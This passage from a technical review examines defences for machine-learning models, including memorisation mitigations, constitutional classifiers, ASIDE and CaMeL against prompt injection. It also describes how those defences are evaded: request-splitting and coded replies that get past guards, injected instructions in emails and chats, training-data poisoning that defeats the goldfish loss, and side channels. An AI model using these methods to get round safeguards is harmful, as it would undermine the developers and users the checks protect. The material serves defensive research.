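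*ADBM* (2024) describes a stronger test that computes the full gradient, averages it over many random runs and runs PGD for many steps. Adding more runs or steps did not make the attack more successful, which suggests that the search was thorough enough. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), re-evaluations showed that researchers had overestimated the gains from purification, and one re-evaluation measured 45.83% accuracy under attack. Purification still offers some protection, but *Keep It Real* (2025) lists the computation it requires as a major drawback.

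Purification may suit other models less well than classifiers. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that purification rarely restores the clean image and more often smooths the attacker's change into something more regular. A classifier can tolerate this if enough of the image remains to recognise the class, but an autoencoder would reproduce whatever the purifier had altered. However, Mohus and Li report that a much simpler cleaning step helped super-resolution networks, which enlarge images. Shrinking an attacked image by one pixel and then resizing it brought the network's output closer to the correct image.

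It's unclear what purification would do against jailbreaks. It moves unnatural inputs towards natural ones, so it might remove a suffix of random characters, but it might not change a harmful request in plain English, which is already natural.

### Removing duplicates and skipping tokens

The simplest way to reduce memorisation is to remove duplicates before training. Lee and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models trained on deduplicated text produced memorised passages about a tenth as often. However, deduplication software can miss near-copies, such as a news story with a different header on every site.

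Even removing every copy of a passage from the training data may not stop a language model from reproducing it. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) tests this with several versions of a passage, each with random tokens in different places. No version shares a long run of tokens with the original, but together they contain all of it. A model fine-tuned on them may complete the original word for word.

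Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, changed the training loss instead. Their goldfish loss skips about one token in k:

$$L=-\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_i G_i\,\log P(x_i\,|\,x_{<i})$$

Here G_i is 0 for a skipped token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens not skipped. The model still receives the skipped tokens as context, but it is not trained to predict them. When it later reproduces the passage, it has to predict them from the general patterns of language it has learned.

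A model that gives each memorised token a probability of 0.999 reproduces a 256-token passage without a mistake 77% of the time. If it must guess every fourth token and gives the right one a probability of 0.95, that falls to 3%. For a 16-token passage it is still about 80%, so making the model guess every fourth token does little to stop short quotations.

The skipped tokens must be the same in every copy of a passage. If training skipped a random quarter of the tokens each time, a given token would have about a one-in-a-million chance of being skipped in all of ten copies, and the model would eventually learn the whole text. Hans and colleagues therefore decide whether to skip each token using a hash, a number that depends only on the h tokens before it. A small h causes the model to miss common phrases. With h = 7, it might never learn to end "the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power"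 correctly. They recommend h = 13.

In a test designed to provoke memorisation, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained for 100 passes over the same 100 Wikipedia articles. It memorised 84 of them with the ordinary loss and none with the goldfish loss at k = 4. In a separate experiment with a smaller model, the goldfish loss hardly changed benchmark scores, but at k = 4 a model has to process 26.7 billion tokens to learn from 20 billion.

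The goldfish loss gives much weaker protection against membership inference, because the model still learns from most of each document. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, an attack based on the loss alone found over 95% of members in the ordinary model and under 10% at k = 3 or 4. But a better attack, which also measures how compressible the text is, still found well over 60%.

Hans and colleagues left open whether the goldfish loss, which skips some tokens in training, would work on much larger models. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), it reduced exact copying by models with 70 and 405 billion parameters to about the level for text they had not been trained on in the experiment. Copying rose slightly as the larger model trained, probably because it had already memorised some of the skipped tokens in earlier training. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) reports a large effect from skipping 2%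 of tokens. After an 8-billion-parameter model had seen passages 128 times, its continuations mostly scored above 0.95 on Rouge-L, a measure of overlap on which a perfect copy scores 1. With the goldfish loss, scores stayed below 0.4.

In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) used the loss to train open language models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. They inserted passages from old books into the data up to 128 times. However often a passage appeared, the 70-billion-parameter model's continuations scored between 0.18 and 0.19, about the same as for passages it had never seen. Some continuations repeated themselves, which could by itself lower the score, but the scores stayed as low when random sampling removed the repetition.

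Of the 10,672 passages that Hernández-Cano and colleagues tested, 22 scored at least 0.7. All 22 came from famous works, such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution, which also appeared many times elsewhere in the training data. Each hash was computed from 50 tokens, and the planted passages had a line break about every 21.5 tokens, so every hash depended on at least two line breaks. A web page that broke the lines differently had different tokens skipped, and the model could learn from one version the tokens skipped in the other. Computing each hash from fewer tokens and removing line breaks first would reduce this problem, but small differences in wording would still cause some mismatches.

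An attacker can exploit the same weakness. *PoisonedParrot* (2025) describes poisoned training samples that each contain a short fragment of a copyrighted text. If the fragments are shorter than h, the hash also depends on the surrounding words, so training skips different tokens in different samples. The attack remained largely effective at h = 13 and h = 7, and was only slightly less effective at an impractical h = 3.

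### Filtering copied text

A developer who can't retrain a model can instead change how it generates text. TokenSwap, from *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025), takes the probabilities for common grammatical words from a small second model that is less likely to have memorised the passage. Like the goldfish loss, it disrupts recall of some tokens, and the paper reports comparable results without retraining. It works less well on mathematical writing, where the model still copied 1.80% of test sequences exactly, compared with 0.10% for stories.

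Other filters compare the output with protected texts. MemFree blocks any token that would complete a forbidden sequence of a fixed length, but it leaves the words before that token in place. *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) presents BloomScrub, which checks the finished reply instead. BloomScrub stores every 25-character string from the protected texts in a Bloom filter, a compact table that sometimes reports a match by mistake but never misses a real one. It joins overlapping matches into longer quotations. If a quotation exceeds the permitted length, a language model rewrites the reply and the system checks it again. After a set number of failed attempts, the system can decline to answer.

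The table shows results on two sets of news articles. Overlap is the length, in characters, of the longest match between any reply and the original article. The last two columns show the system's scores on factual questions, in percent.

| Method | Overlap, NewsSpan | Overlap, NewsQA | Answers, NewsSpan | Answers, NewsQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 542 | 314 | 47.9 | 27.7 |
| System prompt | 542 | 575 | 44.2 | 27.4 |
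| MemFree | 73 | 164 | 45.0 | 25.8 |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 50 | 47.8 | 27.7 |

A system prompt discouraging copying did not by itself shorten the worst overlap, and on NewsQA the overlap grew. BloomScrub removed the long quotations with almost no loss in answer quality. If the system declines to answer whenever rewriting fails, BloomScrub guarantees that no quotation exceeds the permitted length.

That guarantee covers only word-for-word quotation from texts in the filter. Zhang and colleagues ignore differences in spacing, punctuation and capital letters, but a translation or close paraphrase would pass. A copy might also pass if the user asked the model to write every "e" as "3". The memorised text also stays in the model, so anyone with the weights may be able to recover it by running the model without the filter.

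## Which architectural principles are expected to transfer, and which have been tested?

A filter such as BloomScrub protects a system without changing the model inside it. Security engineers often take this approach because they can rarely prove that every part of a system is sound. They restrict what each part may read and do, and those restrictions don't depend on whether a model classifies inputs or generates text.

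Researchers expected attacks to transfer as well. Papernot and colleagues argued in 2016 that the algorithms for crafting adversarial inputs extend naturally beyond classification. In their examples, an attacker alters the data behind a market forecast to get the prediction he wants, or changes a video frame so that a game-playing program takes a wrong action. They also expected that attacks could make an unsupervised feature extractor produce a meaningless representation. This proved right for encoders, where gradient attacks needed little more than a new loss function. Their examples did not include text generators, and many jailbreaks rewrite the whole request, which those algorithms were not designed to do.

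For defences, *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) used the design principles in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 computer security paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, to find out what machine learning lacked. Papernot proposed most of his applications of the principles without testing them in experiments. The principles have a mixed record even in ordinary software. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (Smith, 2012) found that least privilege and separation of privilege had become standard practice, while complete mediation had not.

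### Five principles for classifiers and generators

**Fail-safe defaults** means that a system allows only what is explicitly permitted, so it refuses anything its designers did not consider. A classifier can withhold predictions made with low confidence. Papernot warns that attackers can raise a network's confidence artificially, so he suggests also finding the training examples whose internal representations are closest to the input's. If their labels disagree, the system should not answer. Similarly, a generator can release only replies that pass a test of what is permitted, as VALID does for chatbots with a narrow subject. A filter that blocks only the harmful replies it recognises does not follow this principle, because it lets all other harmful replies through.

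**Complete mediation** means checking every access. For a classifier, a monitor would screen each query and each prediction. Many services have users they can't identify, so access can't depend on identity alone. Papernot proposes running the model in isolation and judging the input and output together before releasing the answer. A generator needs the same check on its prompts and replies, and on each action it takes through other software.

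**Least privilege** means giving each program only the powers its job requires. Papernot suggests that a classifier could work on encrypted inputs, and that a system could lose access to its training data once training ends. The second idea transfers badly to a generator that has memorised its data. For example, deleting *1984* from the training data would not remove the near-complete copy in Llama 3.1 70B. Limits on actions transfer better, since an assistant that only summarises email doesn't need permission to send it.

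**Separation of privilege** means requiring two parties or checks to agree before an action is allowed. *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a missile launch that two parties must approve. For a classifier, Papernot suggests an ensemble trained on independently collected data, so that poisoning one source is not enough. For a generator, a payment could require both the model's request and a person's approval. The checks must be independent. If an attack gets past each of two checks 10% of the time, it gets past both 1% of the time when their errors are independent, but up to 10% when they fail on the same attacks.

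**Open design** means security should not depend on keeping the mechanism secret. Hiding a classifier's parameters gives little protection, because an attacker can query the classifier, train a substitute on its answers, and find attacks on the substitute that also work on the original. Differential privacy follows this principle, since its guarantee holds against an attacker who knows the algorithm. Defences for generators should too, because attackers can query chatbots just as easily.

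PATE, which trains a model on noisy votes from several teacher models, is a small test of fail-safe defaults. Papernot reports that releasing a label only when the teachers strongly agreed improved both accuracy and privacy.

### Guards on prompts and replies

Anthropic's work on guard classifiers is the clearest test of complete mediation for language models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model writes example prompts and replies for each kind. The researchers add translations, paraphrases and known styles of jailbreak, then train one classifier to check prompts and another to check replies. After every token, the reply classifier estimates how likely the full reply is to be harmful, and stops the reply if the estimate passes a threshold.

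An early version of the guard protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. About 183 people spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a subject. None of them reported a method that got answers to all ten test questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. But this version was unusable because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. A programming error also let users receive up to 128 tokens after the guard had detected harm, which shows that complete mediation depends on the surrounding software as well as on the classifier.

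Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version to block help with chemical weapons. In automated tests, it reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to below 5%. It increased refusals of ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, with a larger increase for chemistry questions, and added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. These tests used attacks prepared in advance, so they are weaker evidence than the human trial of how well the defence handles attackers who adapt.

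Using two classifiers stopped more attacks than using one. On a sample of the human testers' prompts, about 14% of attacks succeeded against a model with only its safety training, 2% with a prompt classifier added, and 0.5% with both a prompt classifier and a reply classifier.

In further testing, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that separate guards for prompts and replies share a weakness. An attacker can split a request into parts that look harmless, or get a reply in coded language that makes sense only with the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the two guards with an exchange classifier, which checks each reply together with its prompt. Papernot had proposed a similar joint check of inputs and outputs for classifiers.

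The exchange classifier used 50% more compute than the separate guards, so the developers added a first stage that uses less compute and passes only suspicious exchanges to the full classifier. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations that the protected model has already computed. They estimate that a probe for a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate small language model. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage.

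The table compares the systems. A jailbreak is serious if it got the system to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Guard | Relative computing cost | Serious jailbreaks per million attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 18.71 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.85 | 0.038% |
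| Two-stage classifier | 27.8 | 8.78 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 5.05 | 0.050% |

If the separate classifiers added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as in the 2025 paper, the final system would add only about 1%. Its refusal rate of one query in 2,000 (0.05%) is far below the 0.38 percentage points measured in 2025, but most of the drop had already come with the newer version of the separate classifiers.

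The evidence that the final system is more robust than the others is weaker. Its jailbreak rate comes from one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 serious jailbreaks on average, but they would produce one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also protected different versions of Claude, and the test questions changed during the work.

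A guard turns part of the problem back into classification, with two classes, harmful and harmless. People must define those classes and supply examples, so defences that need labels become usable again. For example, noisy voting could certify a guard's verdict against small changes to a prompt.

The guard can also be evaded, just as a classifier can. An attacker needs an exchange that the main model will continue and the guard will wrongly judge harmless. Expert testers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using substantial effort and automated tools. Evasion can make the main model's answers worse, which gives some extra protection. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack designed to get past guards, and to 32.3% under another. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers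 may find methods that reduce accuracy even less.

These experiments only partly tested open design. Sharma and colleagues described the system's architecture to the testers but withheld some details from the paper for security reasons.

### Training a model to separate instructions from data

Computers can mark memory as data so that the processor won't run it as a program. But a language model receives its instructions and documents as one sequence of tokens, so it can treat a prompt injection hidden in an email as an instruction. Separating instructions from data applies the principle of least privilege to text, because the model should be able to use a document's contents in its answer without following instructions in the document.

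Two methods from 2024 train the model to ignore instructions in documents. StruQ marks the real instruction and the data with reserved tokens, which the software removes from incoming documents so that an attacker can't forge them. It then fine-tunes the model to answer the real instruction when a document contains an injected one. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of replies to prefer the one that follows the real instruction over the one that follows the injected instruction. Both are forms of adversarial training, so their robustness to new kinds of injection has to be tested.

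ASIDE changes the model's input layer instead. Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, give each token one embedding when it belongs to an instruction and a rotated version when it belongs to data. The rotation takes the numbers in the embedding two at a time:

$$(a,\,b)\ \longrightarrow\ (-b,\,a)$$

For example, (3, 4) becomes (−4, 3). The two vectors have the same length and are at right angles, since their dot product, 3 × (−4) + 4 × 3, is 0. The angles between data tokens also stay the same, so the model can still use the relationships it has learned between words. The network receives each token's role as part of its input, so it doesn't have to infer the role from the surrounding text.

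Zverev and colleagues fine-tuned several models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on ordinary instructions, without any examples of attacks. The comparison models were trained the same way, with special tokens and a written explanation to mark the data. Averaged over the models, ASIDE reduced the success rate of injected instructions from 14.7% to 4.9% on the text part of the BIPIA benchmark and from 15.3% to 8.8% on the code part. On two tests based on StruQ, the rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1% and from 45% to 36%. Usefulness stayed about the same on most measures. An earlier method, which adds a learned vector to each data token, hardly helped, so giving data a different embedding was not enough by itself.

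The rotation makes data recognisable but doesn't stop the model from following instructions in it. Later layers still mix data with instructions, and unlike a Lipschitz bound on an encoder, ASIDE sets no limit on how much an injected instruction can change the output. The software must also identify which text is data. An email program can do this, but a chatbot may not be able to when a user pastes a question and a web page into the same message.

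### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL in 2025 and designed it to limit what can happen if a model follows an injected instruction. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's design and adds a further check. CaMeL uses two language models. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program that calls tools, such as functions for reading or sending messages. The quarantined model processes untrusted text but can't call any tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.

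Suppose a user asks an assistant to find Bob's email address in a group chat and tell him that a meeting is at three. The program has three steps:

1. Read the chat.
2. Ask the quarantined model for Bob's address.
3. Send the message to that address.

An attacker who has posted in the chat may get the quarantined model to return the wrong address, but can't add a step that deletes files, because the privileged model wrote the program from the user's request and never received the chat.

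An attacker could still divert the message, so CaMeL labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy written in advance checks the labels and allows or blocks the call. For example, a policy could block any message to an address taken from an untrusted source.

CaMeL therefore ensures that untrusted text can't change the program and that a tool runs only if the policy accepts the labels on its inputs. Both guarantees hold for any wording of the injected instruction, so unlike most certificates for prompts, they don't need a radius. CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the values are correct. If the program forwards an email only when it is urgent, an attacker can still influence that decision by making the email look urgent.

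The guarantee assumes that the user's request is trustworthy, that the labels and the interpreter are correct, and that someone has written suitable policies. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, a response from a security company, Tallam and Miller (2025) point out that an attacker may persuade a user to enter a malicious request. They also note that an injected instruction can survive in a summary and mislead the person who reads it, even if it triggers no tool call.

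The policies can also block legitimate work. In the example, the user wants to send a message to an address from the chat, and the strict policy prevents it. Tallam and Miller report that CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for assistants that use tools, and attribute many of the failures to treating all untrusted inputs as equally risky. They give no completion rate for the same assistant without CaMeL, which would also fail some tasks, so we can't tell how many failures the defence added. They suggest allowing low-risk actions, such as reading a calendar, after a basic check, and requiring stronger approval for payments. They also say the second model roughly doubles the number of model calls.

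CaMeL checks each call only when the program reaches it. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension converts the program into a finite set of states and checks all its possible paths before it runs. One of their rules for payments is

$$\mathbf{AG}\big(\text{send money}\Rightarrow\neg(\text{recipient tainted}\ \lor\ \text{amount tainted})\big).$$

AG means "in every state on every path", and a value is tainted if it depends on an untrusted source. Under the rule, no path may send money when untrusted text has influenced the recipient or the amount. If a program breaks a rule, the checker finds a path that breaks it, which the privileged model can use to repair the program. For example, it might add a missing approval step before disconnecting a computer from a network. The checker assumes that a loop can repeat any number of times. This keeps possible violations in the analysis but can cause the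 checker to reject safe programs.

### Confining private records

Saltzer and Schroeder define confinement as letting a borrowed program use data while preventing it from releasing them. Unlike differential privacy, confinement would keep the records out of the shared model altogether and control who can use those records.

One way to protect patient records is to keep them in a separate store and check a doctor's permissions before adding a patient's file to the prompt. The model can't quote a file it never receives, however someone words the question. Deleting the file also removes it from future prompts, as long as no copies remain in logs, caches or search indexes.

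An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains on private records and attaches to a general model only for authorised users. Removing the adapter restores the original model. However, training mixes the records together, so an access check can only allow or block the whole adapter. If it contains information from 500 patients and a doctor may see the files of only 20, no permission setting can limit the doctor to those 20. Deleting one patient's influence normally requires retraining the adapter. Separate adapters would give finer control, but each would have less training data. Training the adapter with differential privacy would limit what it reveals about each patient, but would reduce its quality to some extent.

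Neither design controls what happens after an authorised request. The reply may contain the record, and the user can copy it elsewhere. If the prompt also contains an untrusted document, an instruction injected in that document may cause the model to send the record to someone else. CaMeL's labels can prevent this when they list who may read each value, because a policy can then block messages to anyone not listed.

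Information can still leak through side channels, which are indirect signs of what a program is doing. Tallam and Miller describe a loop that contacts a website as many times as a secret number. The website's owner can learn the number by counting the contacts, even though none of them contains anything private. An error that occurs only when a secret meets some condition reveals whether the secret meets it, and twenty well-chosen conditions can distinguish about a million possible values. Running time can also reveal secrets. Tallam and Miller propose fixed limits on loops, uniform handling of errors and constant running times, all of which make the system slower or less flexible.

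The table summarises the evidence for each principle when the model is a generator.

| Principle | Reason to expect transfer | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe defaults | A system can refuse any kind of output | VALID's limit on off-topic replies | Works for narrow subjects, but a general chatbot has no list of permitted replies |
| Complete mediation | A guard can check text before its release | Human and automated attacks on constitutional classifiers | Few jailbreaks and refusals, but experts still found ways past the two-stage guard |
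| Least privilege, by training | A model can learn which text is data | ASIDE on four injection tests | Fewer successful attacks, but 4.9% to 36% still worked |
| Least privilege, by system design | Software outside the model controls its actions | CaMeL's design and its use on AgentDojo | Untrusted text can't change the program; 67% of tasks completed, with no baseline reported |
| Separation of privilege | An attack must get past two checks | Prompt and reply classifiers together | Attack success of 0.5%, compared with 2% for the prompt classifier alone |
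| Open design | Attackers can query any public model | Testers knew the guard's architecture | No universal jailbreak of the early version, but some details stayed secret |
| Confinement | A model can't repeat a record it never receives | Reasoning from the design, without an experiment | Access checks can protect a store, but adapters mix records and side channels remain |
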